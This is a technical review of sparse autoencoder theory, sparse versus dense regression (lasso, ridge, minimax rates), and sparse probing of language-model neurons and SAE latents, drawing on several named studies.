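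Cui and colleagues' first theorem covers feature directions that form opposite pairs or regular polygons, and gives a closed-form solution in which the SAE's directions D exactly match the true ones. Even then, the SAE's code, ẑ = ReLU(DᵀDz), can differ from the true feature strengths z. In their first example, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the weakest feature has the largest value in the code. They call this *feature shrinking*, or *feature vanishing* when it removes features completely.

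But this code reconstructs the activation exactly. The second and third directions are opposites, so the code (0.5, 0.2 + t, t) gives the same activation for every t. No decoder could determine the true strengths, because the network's representation doesn't contain that information.

The second example uses the three directions at 120° to each other. The true strengths are (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). The directions sum to zero, so some of this error is unavoidable too. Of the non-negative codes that reproduce the input, (0.4, 0.2, 0) has the smallest total, so the rest of the error comes from the encoder and is again the amortisation gap.

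Cui and colleagues then consider the case where S approaches 1, so that almost every input with any active feature has only one. They argue that if no two feature directions have a positive inner product, the true directions are optimal and give the correct codes. They add that no other solution is optimal when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. In a test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, SAE latents responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser.

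Leaving out the sparsity penalty weakens these results considerably. Without it, a tied ReLU SAE with 2d latents can reconstruct every activation exactly, whatever the features are, with a pair of opposite latents along each of any d perpendicular axes. These resemble the pairs of dense latents that Sun and Stolfo found. Four such latents reconstruct the three directions at 120° with zero error. The closed-form solution does not, so it can't be optimal once the SAE has a fourth latent. The proof uses only the condition that the gradient is zero, which doesn't establish a minimum.

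The uniqueness claim has a similar problem. Suppose four features point in opposite pairs along the two axes of a plane, and only one is active at a time. Four latents rotated by 45° from the features also reconstruct every activation exactly. An L1 penalty would favour the true directions, because one latent with strength 1 incurs a smaller penalty than two with strength 0.71 each. Allowing only one active latent would also rule out the rotated solution.

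In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) let the encoder and decoder have different weights, and they also find solutions with zero error that recover no true features. Their analysis omits biases too. It relies on an approximation that they establish only when each of m features is active on at most 1/m of inputs, which means an average of at most one active feature per input.

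Cui and colleagues need inner products that are never positive because their SAEs have no biases. If two directions have an inner product of 0.1, each feature slightly activates the other's latent, and only a negative bias can prevent this. But in d dimensions, at most 2d directions can have no positive inner products with each other. A layer with 2,304 dimensions can therefore hold at most 4,608 such directions, far fewer than the 32,768 latents of the SAEs above, so the theorems about extreme sparsity don't cover superposition on that scale.

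The conclusion about exact codes still holds, because O'Neill and colleagues' proof of the amortisation gap also implies it. Learning the right directions seems to require much less sparsity. The SAEs in the 50-feature model learned them with 11 features active at a time, although that model had no superposition.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) is a useful comparison because its analysis includes both an L1 penalty and a decoder bias. It assumes ideal codes in place of an encoder, and gives a condition that the features must satisfy for a dictionary to be locally optimal. For two features, let s be the strength of feature 2 and m its mean over all inputs. On inputs where feature 1 is inactive, the range of (s − m)/m must include −cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two features' directions.

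If feature 2 is independent of feature 1 and has strength 1 on a share p of inputs and zero on the rest, this range runs from −1 to 1/p − 1. When p is at most ½, the range covers every possible angle. When p is 0.8, it ends at 0.25, so the condition fails only if the cosine between the two directions is below −0.25. Even fairly dense features can therefore meet the condition, but a feature that appears only alongside another fails it, however rare it is, unless their directions are identical. For example, "France" always has a strength of zero when "country" is inactive, so the range contains only −1.

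Passing Dorrell's test does not guarantee that training will find the features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic features nested in this way. In the two-feature case, the ideal solution merges nested features, but none of the 200 SAEs merged them or recovered the full dictionary. All reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, using codes about ten times denser than the true ones. So a trained SAE can have dense codes even when the features are sparse.

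### Variation spread over many directions

Even with a perfect dictionary, a sparsity penalty can remove most of what a network represents about something. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, study this with a simplified model of text that contains step-by-step reasoning. They write the activation as

x = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that often accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait". The term g stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It is random, has an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over r other directions. All the directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains every one of them.

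With the usual L1 shrinkage, the cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The other strengths have a typical size of b/√r, so more of them fall below λ/2 and vanish as r grows. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected sum of their squares after the penalty is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√r / (2b)

When a = b = 1 and λ/2 = 0.1, the cue keeps 90% of its strength however large r is. The other directions keep about 15% of their combined squared strength when r = 100, and about 1% when r = 400. For a TopK SAE, the share that the other directions keep is at most (K/r)(2 log(2r) + 2), which is 30% for K = 32 and r = 2,000.

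The latents' directions are correct throughout, so this problem is different from mixing. It arises because the theorem assumes a dense code, in which each piece of reasoning uses all r directions a little. If each piece used a few directions strongly instead, the penalty would not eliminate those strengths. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

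The experiments tested latents that fired much more on reasoning than on other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these latents also fired when a few associated words were inserted into text without reasoning. For the latents examined further, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No latent passed all the tests for representing reasoning itself.

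We would expect this if SAEs keep the cue and lose the rest. But choosing latents by how strongly they distinguish two kinds of text would favour cue words anyway, so the results don't show that sparsity is the cause. Ma and colleagues also point out that examining latents one at a time could have missed information about reasoning that is spread across many of them.

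## What happens to the lasso when every coefficient matters?

In Ma and colleagues' model, a sparsity penalty removed most of a signal because the signal was spread thinly over many directions. A sparse probe can fail in the same way. If a label depends slightly on each of 10,000 latents, a lasso fitted to them may set nearly all the coefficients to zero. Statisticians have worked out how large the resulting error is and how much better other methods can do.

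### Soft thresholding

The lasso's standard guarantee is a squared error of order σ²s log p / n, where σ² is the noise variance. As Bellec (2025) summarises in *The Lasso error is bounded iff its active set size is bounded*, when p is much larger than n this guarantee requires the limits on correlated predictors described earlier, a ratio (s/n) log(p/s) that goes to zero, and a large enough penalty. A penalty only 1% below the smallest adequate level can give terrible results.

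The rate is easiest to derive for an *orthogonal design*, where the predictors are uncorrelated in the sample and have a mean square of 1. Least squares then estimates each coefficient separately, as zⱼ = βⱼ plus noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n. As described earlier, the lasso then moves each estimate towards zero by λ/2 and zeroes any smaller than that:

β̂ⱼ = sign(zⱼ) · max(|zⱼ| − t, 0), where t = λ/2.

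This is *soft thresholding*. The largest of p estimates that contain only noise is typically about σ√(2 log p / n), so setting t to this value, the *universal threshold*, removes nearly all irrelevant predictors. A coefficient well above t then has an expected squared error of t² from shrinkage plus σ²/n from noise. For s such coefficients, the total is

s(2 log p + 1)σ²/n,

which is the standard rate. A coefficient well below t becomes zero, which adds βⱼ² to the error. That is a small amount for one coefficient, but a dense vector may have thousands of them.

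### The same signal in ten coefficients and in ten thousand

Suppose that n = p = 10,000, the noise variance is 1 and the squared coefficients sum to 1. Each least-squares estimate has a standard error of 0.01, and the universal threshold is 0.043. Because the design is orthogonal, the squared error of the coefficients equals the squared error of the predictions, excluding label noise.

In the first case, ten coefficients equal 0.316 and the rest are zero. The lasso keeps all ten and shrinks each by 0.043, for a total error of about 0.019. On average, it selects only 0.2 of the 9,990 irrelevant predictors. About 95% of the error is shrinkage bias, which debiasing methods are designed to remove.

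Suppose instead that all 10,000 coefficients equal 0.01, which keeps the total squared signal at 1. Each coefficient is one standard error from zero and less than a quarter of the threshold. Noise lifts about five of the estimates above the threshold, and shrinkage reduces those to about 0.003. The lasso sets the rest to zero, so its error is about 1, the same as guessing zero for every coefficient would give.

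Ordinary least squares also has an error of 1, because it adds noise with a variance of 0.0001 to each of the 10,000 coefficients. Ridge divides every least-squares estimate by 1 + λ, which gives a total error of

(λ² · 1 + 1)/(1 + λ)².

The first 1 is the total squared signal and the second is the total noise. The error is smallest, at 0.5, when λ = 1 and ridge halves every estimate. The coefficients affect this formula only through their total squared signal, so ridge has the same error when ten coefficients carry the whole signal.

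The universal threshold is meant for sparse signals, and a lower one helps the lasso here. With the best threshold, about 0.007, the lasso's error on the dense signal is 0.70. This is still worse than ridge, and the solution is hardly sparse because it keeps about 64% of the predictors. The best threshold for the ten-coefficient signal is also lower than the universal one. It halves the error to about 0.01 but keeps about 85 irrelevant predictors. *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang and Huang, 2008) cites earlier work with a consistent general result, that a lasso tuned for prediction accuracy does not, in general, select the right predictors.

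| True coefficients | Lasso, universal threshold | Lasso, best threshold | Least squares | Ridge, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 0.316 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 of 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 of 0.1 | 19.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.99 |

In the last row the signal is dense and strong, with a total squared size of 100. Every coefficient exceeds the universal threshold, so the lasso selects exactly the right predictors. But it also shrinks all 10,000 coefficients, which makes its error 19 times that of least squares.

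More data can widen the gap between the lasso and the other two methods, least squares and ridge, before narrowing it. With 100,000 samples and 10,000 coefficients of 0.01, the error is 0.10 for least squares, 0.09 for ridge and 0.96 for the lasso. The universal threshold has fallen only to 0.014, which is still above the coefficients. With a million samples, the errors are 0.19 for the lasso and 0.01 for the other two.

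### Many nonzero coefficients, few large ones

The lasso can do well even if every coefficient is nonzero, as long as most are much smaller than the largest. Suppose the j-th largest coefficient is 0.78/j, which again gives a total squared signal of about 1. With 10,000 samples, only the 18 largest coefficients exceed the universal threshold. The lasso's expected error is at most about 0.07, while ridge still has an error of 0.5. Roughly half of the lasso's bound comes from shrinking the large coefficients and half from dropping the small ones.

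Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓq-balls*, give the general rate. They measure sparsity by R = Σ|βⱼ|^q for some q between 0 and 1, which is small when a few coefficients hold most of the signal. At most R/t^q coefficients can exceed t, and each contributes about t² to the error, for a total of Rt^(2−q). The squares of the remaining coefficients also sum to at most Rt^(2−q). Since t² is of order σ² log p / n, the error is of order

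R(σ² log p / n)^(1−q/2).

Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the predictors, no method can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor. For q = 0, where R is the number of nonzero coefficients, they note that the lasso achieves the best rate but needs somewhat stronger conditions than a search over all sets of s predictors.

However, the theorem for q above zero does not cover fully dense signals. It requires p/(R·n^(q/2)) to grow as a power of p, and in the example with 10,000 coefficients all equal to 0.01, this ratio is 1 for every q.

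Zhang and Huang allow a few large coefficients plus many small ones whose absolute values have a limited sum. They argue that trying to select every nonzero coefficient no longer makes sense in this setting. They prove that if small sets of predictors are not too correlated, the lasso selects a number of predictors proportional to the number of large coefficients, including every predictor whose coefficient is above a certain size. Their bound on the signal the selected predictors miss includes the threshold times the sum of the small coefficients' absolute values. In the dense example that product is 0.043 × 100 = 4.3, which is more than the whole signal, so the bound is useless.

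### How well any method can do on a dense signal

Dicker (2012), in *Optimal Estimation and Prediction for Dense Signals in High-Dimensional Linear Models*, asked how small the error can be when the predictors are independent Gaussian variables and we know only that the coefficient vector has at most a certain length. Ridge with the right penalty is *asymptotically minimax*, meaning that as p grows, its worst-case error approaches the lowest any method can achieve.

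Ridge does well because nothing in this problem distinguishes one direction from another. If the coefficients were independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the best estimate would be their average given the data, which is what ridge computes. In high dimensions, such draws give a vector of nearly fixed length in a random direction. For a method with no preferred directions, that vector is about as hard to estimate as any vector of the same length.

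With noise variance and total squared signal both equal to 1, Dicker's formula gives these errors for ridge:

| p/n | Ridge error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

The error at p = n is 0.62 instead of 0.5 because random predictors are correlated by chance. These correlations increase the error of least squares far more. That error is about 9 at p = 0.9n and grows without limit as p approaches n.

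Consistent estimation over this whole class of signals therefore requires p/n to go to zero. If p is larger than n, the samples span only n of the p dimensions. On average, a vector in a random direction has a fraction n/p of its squared length in that subspace, and the data contain no information about the rest, which is 90% when p = 10n. As p/n goes to infinity, guessing zero for every coefficient becomes minimax too. In contrast, the lasso can estimate a sparse vector well when p is many times n.

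Ridge's advantage also depends on knowing how the predictors are correlated. Dicker (2011), in *Dense Signals, Linear Estimators, and Out-of-Sample Prediction for High-Dimensional Linear Models*, found that ridge predicts best if the covariance matrix is known or well estimated. Otherwise, multiplying all the least-squares estimates by one shrinkage factor may work about as well. For a probe, unlabelled text could provide a good estimate of this matrix, which doesn't depend on the labels.

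### When the lasso's error stays bounded

Bellec studies the lasso without assuming any sparsity, when p and n grow in proportion and the threshold stays at a fixed number of standard errors. The predictors are Gaussian and not too strongly correlated. Bellec proves that the lasso's error stays bounded if and only if the number of selected predictors stays below n by at least a fixed fraction of n.

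One direction of the proof is fairly intuitive. If the lasso selects, say, at most 0.9n predictors, the data separate them well enough that a large error in the coefficients would produce a large error in the fit. The lasso chooses coefficients that fit well, so their error must be limited.

The other direction is more surprising, because ridge can keep all p predictors and still have a bounded error. At the lasso's solution, every selected predictor has the same absolute correlation with the residuals, set by the penalty, so selecting many predictors requires large residuals. But Bellec shows that if the error is bounded, the residuals must shrink towards zero as the number of selected predictors approaches n, so that number cannot get too close to n.

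This gives a useful check for sparse probes. If a lasso trained on 1,000 labelled examples selects 980 latents, the penalty is probably too small. Passing the check is much less informative, because a bounded error can still be large. In the dense example with n = p, the lasso selects about five of the 10,000 predictors and has a bounded error of 1, but it has learned almost nothing.

Bellec also gives a new proof of an earlier result on how sparse the coefficients must be to guarantee that the lasso's error stays bounded for any fixed penalty, however small. For uncorrelated predictors, the limit is the same as for recovering a code without noise by basis pursuit. With n samples and 2n predictors, it is about 0.385n nonzero coefficients. Above this limit, some coefficient vectors make the lasso's error arbitrarily large.

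### The cost of setting coefficients to zero

Even with few predictors and plenty of data, an estimator that reliably finds the zero coefficients must estimate some others badly. Leeb and Pötscher (2007) prove in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* that if an estimator sets zero coefficients to exactly zero with a probability approaching one, its worst-case squared error multiplied by the sample size n grows without limit as n increases. For least squares, the same quantity stays bounded.

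In the proof, the true coefficient is c/√n, which is a constant number of standard errors from zero. Data generated with this coefficient are so similar to data generated with a coefficient of zero that the estimator still returns zero with probability approaching one. The squared error times n is then c², which has no upper limit because c can be any number.

For example, suppose an estimator keeps a least-squares estimate only if it is larger than n^(−1/4), and otherwise sets it to zero. With 10,000 samples and a noise variance of 1, the cutoff is 0.1, or ten standard errors. If the true coefficient is 0.05, the estimate is almost always set to zero, giving a squared error 25 times that of least squares. With 100 million samples, the cutoff is 0.01, and for a true coefficient of 0.005 the squared error is 2,500 times that of least squares.

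Removing shrinkage bias doesn't avoid this problem. Leeb and Pötscher simulated the SCAD estimator, whose penalty is designed to leave large coefficients unshrunk. When they tuned it to find the zeros, its worst-case performance relative to least squares worsened as the sample grew. The lasso at the universal threshold has a milder worst case, at least in an orthogonal design, where its error is never more than about 2 log p + 1 times that of least squares. This factor is 19.4 with 10,000 predictors, and the strong dense signal in the first table reaches it.

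The damage in Leeb and Pötscher's theorem occurs at nonzero coefficients close to zero. A sparse vector may have one or two of these, but in a weak dense signal every coefficient may be one.

### The bet on sparsity

The *bet on sparsity* is a well-known argument for using sparse methods even when we don't know whether the signal is sparse. Dicker quotes Friedman and co-authors as saying that we should use a procedure that works for sparse problems because "no procedure does well in dense problems". We gain a lot if the signal is sparse, and would have done badly anyway if it is dense.

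The second half is true if doing well means consistent estimation with p at least as large as n. But in the example with n = p, ridge halves the error on the dense signal, while the lasso at the universal threshold hardly reduces it. The labels have a variance of 2, half signal and half noise, so ridge explains 25% of the variance out of a possible 50%, and the lasso explains essentially none.

Whether betting on sparsity is worthwhile depends on how likely the signal is to be sparse and how the lasso's threshold is tuned. If the sparse and dense signals in the example are equally likely, the average error is 0.51 for the lasso at the universal threshold and 0.50 for ridge. With the best threshold in each case, the lasso's average error is about 0.36, lower than ridge's. With 100,000 samples, ridge has an error of 0.09 on either signal, while the lasso at the universal threshold averages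 0.48.

The argument is strongest when predictors greatly outnumber samples. At p = 10n, ridge's error on a dense signal is 0.95, so choosing a sparse method instead loses at most a twentieth of the signal. *Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) applies the bet on sparsity in this setting, noting that a dense coefficient vector is then impossible to estimate correctly and that a sparse predictor requires fewer measurements, for instance in a medical test based on a few genes. A probe with 16,000 latents and 1,000 labelled examples has a similar ratio of predictors to samples.

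Even then, the bet only justifies using a sparse method to predict. It doesn't show that the selected latents are the ones the label depends on, since a sparse model can predict well even when it selects the wrong latents. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) quotes a more cautious version by Hastie and co-authors, who warn that an absolute-value penalty will not work well if the truth is not sparse "in the chosen bases".

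Minimax theory doesn't settle which method to use either. The lasso achieves the best worst-case rate over sparse vectors, and ridge is asymptotically minimax over all vectors of limited length, so the preferred method depends on which class of vectors we choose. One open problem that Maleki and colleagues list is refining the minimax framework so that it can compare competing methods.

### The dispute over the "illusion of sparsity"

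In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tried to infer from the data whether a signal is sparse. They used a *spike-and-slab* model, in which each coefficient is nonzero with probability q, and nonzero coefficients follow a normal distribution. They estimated both q and the variance of that distribution, so the model can avoid overfitting either by excluding predictors or by keeping many and shrinking their coefficients.

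Giannone and colleagues applied their model to six well-known economic datasets. Only one, on murder rates in US states, clearly favoured a sparse model. The most important of its 284 predictors was included 65% of the time, and nearly all the others were rarely included. Two datasets favoured using every predictor, and one, with only 68 observations, contained little information either way. For US industrial production, the best value of q was about 0.23, which means including about 30 of 130 predictors, but there was not enough information in the data to identify which 30. When they forced q to be low, clearer patterns of selected predictors appeared. They call this an "illusion of sparsity" because the assumption of sparsity produces the pattern.

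In simulations with 100 predictors and 200 observations, their method usually recovered the true share of nonzero coefficients unless the signal was weak. The lasso greatly overstated sparsity when all 100 predictors mattered. On held-out data, models limited to five or ten predictors made worse forecasts than the full method, except on the murder data. Choosing a single small model was usually worse than averaging over several.

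Fava and Lopes (2020) responded to an earlier version of the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, arguing that the normal distribution itself favours dense models. When this distribution is narrow, including a predictor with a tiny coefficient fits the data almost as well as excluding it, so the model includes many predictors that hardly matter. To test this, they added two predictors of random noise to five of the datasets. The model included these less than 4% of the time in the murder data, but 55% and 56% of the time in data on economic growth, and 48% and 71% of the time in the dataset with 68 observations.

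They also replaced the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, which allows a few coefficients to be much larger than the rest. In data on court rulings, the number of predictors (out of 138) included more than half the time fell from 106 to 30. For industrial production, only 7 of 130 predictors were still included that often.

These results are good evidence that a predictor can have a high inclusion probability without mattering, but weaker evidence that the signals are sparse. With 68 observations, the model may include noise about half the time simply because it has learned little, as Giannone and colleagues had already said of that dataset. Heavier tails also build in a preference for a few large coefficients. Giannone and colleagues report similar results from a version that mixes a wide and a narrow normal distribution, although Fava and Lopes used a different distribution.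 Fava and Lopes didn't test forecasts, so the poor forecasts from small models still count against sparsity. They also agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence.

Both sides asked about sparsity in the original economic variables. Giannone and colleagues point out that the answer can change with the choice of predictors. If a label depends only on the first principal component of the data, it has one nonzero coefficient when we use principal components as predictors, but many when we use the original variables. Similarly, one coefficient on the sum of the predictors could replace the 10,000 equal coefficients. Such a combination always exists, so Giannone and colleagues argue that the question is meaningful only if we choose the predictors without looking at the labels. SAE latents can meet this condition if the SAE was trained on other text, but a label that depends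 on few latents in one SAE may depend on many in another.

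## Does an accurate sparse probe show that a concept is sparsely represented?

A probe can predict a concept accurately from ten neurons even if the network spreads that concept evenly across 10,000, because neurons often carry overlapping information. In the previous section's dense example, by contrast, the predictors were uncorrelated and mattered equally, so ten of the 10,000 could explain almost none of the signal.

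Suppose a concept has strength f, which varies across inputs with a variance of 1, and the network adds f to the activation of each of p neurons. Each neuron also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The average of any q neurons is f plus noise with a variance of 1/q, so a probe on those neurons explains a share

R² = 1/(1 + 1/q) = q/(q + 1)

of the variance in f. One neuron gives 0.5, ten give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99, and it doesn't matter which ones we pick.

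The best linear predictor gives every neuron the same weight, 1/(p + 1), so its coefficient vector is as dense as possible. A ten-neuron probe that gives ten neurons a weight of 1/11 and the rest zero still explains 91% of the variance. With p = 10,000, the probe's squared error as an estimate of the best coefficients is about 0.083. Setting every coefficient to zero would reduce that error to only 0.0001 but would predict nothing. With the uncorrelated predictors of the previous section, a worse estimate of the coefficients could not give better predictions.

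Now suppose that only ten neurons contain f and the other 9,990 contain only noise. A probe on those ten neurons again has an R² of 0.91, so its accuracy is the same whether the concept is in ten neurons or in all 10,000.

### A few hidden causes behind many predictors

*Bad estimation, good prediction* proves a general version of this result, with gene activity as the motivating case. A few biological pathways may influence thousands of genes and also the course of a disease. In the model, m hidden factors f drive both the predictors x and the label y:

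x = Aᵀf + e  y = βᵀf + ε

A and β describe how strongly the factors affect the predictors and the label, respectively, and e and ε are noise. As p grows, each factor must keep affecting a substantial share of the predictors (formally, AAᵀ/p must approach a full-rank matrix). The eigenvalues of the noise covariance Ψ must also stay between two positive constants, which prevents the noise from having a shared component strong enough to look like another factor.

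The coefficients of the best linear predictor are

γ = (AᵀA + Ψ)⁻¹Aᵀβ = Ψ⁻¹Aᵀ(AΨ⁻¹Aᵀ + I)⁻¹β

With one factor, equal effects and independent noise, this gives the weights of 1/(p + 1) in the example. In general, all p coefficients can be nonzero, but the sum of their absolute values stays bounded. Intuitively, each predictor needs less weight when more of them reflect the factors. In the second form of the equation, multiplying by Aᵀ can lengthen a vector by a factor of order √p, while the inverse shrinks it by a factor of order p, so the length of γ is at most of order 1/√p. The sum of the absolute values of a vector's p entries is at most √p times its length, so for γ this sum stays below a constant.

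As in Chatterjee's result, a bounded sum is what the lasso needs for prediction. For general predictors, a basic bound on the lasso's prediction error is of order σ√(log p / n) · Σ|γⱼ|. *Bad estimation, good prediction* improves on this for the factor model. With a suitable penalty and a fixed noise level, the error on the training inputs is at most of order

m^(2/3) · (Σ|γⱼ|)^(2/3) / n

The full bound includes a small term proportional to 1/p, where p is the number of predictors, so the bound falls slightly as p grows. In the usual theory for sparse signals, adding irrelevant predictors makes the bound worse.

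The extra term soon becomes negligible, so the theorem is better evidence that adding predictors does little harm than that it helps. The paper's simulations do show a benefit. They used three factors, each affecting 20% of the predictors, with 100 samples and between 5 and 10,000 predictors. As the number of predictors grew beyond the number of samples, the lasso predicted better on both old and new inputs but estimated the coefficients less accurately. This happened with four noise structures.

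Two decades earlier, in *Persistence in high-dimensional linear predictor selection and the virtue of overparametrization*, Greenshtein and Ritov studied prediction with many more predictors than observations. They limited either the number of nonzero coefficients or the sum of their absolute values, and asked how loose these limits could be. According to *Bad estimation, good prediction*, they concluded that, with enough data, adding many more predictors does not harm the lasso's predictions.

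Under the factor model, the lasso can succeed on a dense coefficient vector when a few factors produce the density, because many predictors then carry the same information. With thousands of separate factors, the bound becomes useless, and according to *Bad estimation, good prediction*, the lasso should not be expected to work.

A language model's layer probably has thousands of features, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the opening example requires only that one feature has some weight on every neuron and that the other features act roughly like independent noise. If their interference is correlated across neurons, averaging removes less of it and the probe's accuracy levels off sooner.

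### Sparse probes on neurons

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to study how many neurons a language model needs to represent a feature. They probed for more than 100 features, such as programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each feature, they trained a probe on 256 neurons, kept the neurons with the largest coefficients, retrained, and repeated until one neuron was left. They took an accurate probe on few neurons as a sign that the representation was sparse, but warned against drawing strong conclusions without further tests.

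In early layers, many single neurons could distinguish a phrase such as "social security" almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of the two words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else. The accuracy of the one-neuron probes had therefore depended on a test set that left out most of what activates the neurons.

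Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in middle layers that seemed to respond to just one kind of context, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. Larger models had sparser representations on average, but mainly of features such as programming languages and facts. Representations of parts of speech and compound words changed little with model size.

They also pointed out that a probe needing several neurons to detect a feature doesn't show that the feature is in superposition. A model might have separate neurons for football players, basketball players and other kinds of athlete. A probe for "athlete" would need all of them, even if each neuron had a single clear meaning.

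A sparse probe may also miss important neurons that are redundant on the probing dataset. In the opening example, a probe limited to ten neurons would leave out 9,990 others that are just as informative. Gurnee and colleagues said that finding all the important neurons requires removing the selected ones and probing again, a test discussed below.

### Sparse probes on SAE latents

If SAE latents match a model's concepts, a probe on a few latents should outperform one on raw activations, especially when the training data are poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and the names of basketball players.

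For each task, they ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between the two classes, then trained an L1-penalised logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five methods that used raw activations: ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

For each of 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score, once from the baselines alone and once from the baselines and SAE probes together, and compared the test scores. Choosing the best of many SAE probes by test score would have favoured SAEs, because some would do well by luck. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score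 on 14 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

They then tried four more difficult conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
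| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets, for example with translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token in a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's maximum over all tokens. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also combine information from several tokens, so most of the apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probes more of the text.

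These results are evidence against the practical value of SAE probes, but they don't show that the concepts are dense. As Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage over raw activations. If the data are good enough for logistic regression to find the right direction, using the true features can improve the probe only slightly.

An accurate sparse probe may not have found the concept it was trained to detect. In the same study, a single latent distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and the AI text in that dataset was more likely to end with a full stop. Another latent identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, although its description was about strings of numbers.

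A latent for the phrase "living room" had a subtler problem. Its AUC was 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. The latent seems to represent the English phrase rather than the concept in every language. More English test data would not have revealed the difference.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, detecting harmful intent in users' requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples, some containing *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on other datasets, which included different jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a harmful prompt.

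Dense probes generalised better than sparse SAE probes, contrary to the expectation that dense probes would pick up accidental patterns in the training data. A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the kind of data it was trained on and 0.999 on a new kind. Probes on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data well. With about 20 latents, SAE probes were nearly perfect on the original kind of data but clearly worse on the new kind. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

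Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations. Harmful intent might not be a simple function of a few concepts, or the SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Accidental patterns might also have their own latents, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not favor the real signal. The dense probe also benefited because the researchers had used SAE latents to find and remove accidental patterns from the data. For example, a question-mark latent separated the classes because only the harmless examples contained questions.

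In the discussion below the post, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote it, argued that the SAE probes should have done better if the SAEs had found a complete and clear set of concepts. The researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiments don't really test SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalise much better than a dense one. In his view, the experiments test a claim about classification, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Nanda replied that the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were poor.

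Marks seems right about what sparse probes can show. Suppose an SAE had perfect latents for weapons, fraud, poisons and hundreds of other harmful subjects, and the label depended on all of them. A probe limited to 20 latents would learn the subjects most common in its training data and miss others in the new data. The probe would fail because the label has a dense coefficient vector, even though every latent was correct.

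This objection doesn't apply to another result from Smith and colleagues. They trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, so the probes could draw on any number of latents. On the new kind of data, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes on the original activations, or 0.039 lower with an SAE trained further on chat data. On the original kind of data, the drop was below 0.003. So the SAEs do seem to discard information that helps a probe generalise, and the probe's sparsity can't explain that part of the gap.

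### An accurate probe on the wrong neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests more directly whether a selected neuron or latent represents the concept. A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. A transcoder's latents are supposed to be easier to interpret than the block's own neurons.

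On the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, single neurons did at least as well as single transcoder latents in all eight models tested. The average AUC in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.856 for neurons and 0.845 for latents, and in Gemma 2 2B it was 0.851 for neurons and 0.780 for latents. If probing accuracy measured how well a neuron or latent represents a concept, these results would suggest that transcoders had made the representation no clearer, and sometimes less clear.

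The exceptions were tasks about two-word phrases, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 more such tasks. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, single latents had an average AUC of about 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for single neurons. Using eight neurons gave an average of at least 0.98, nearly matching the single latents.

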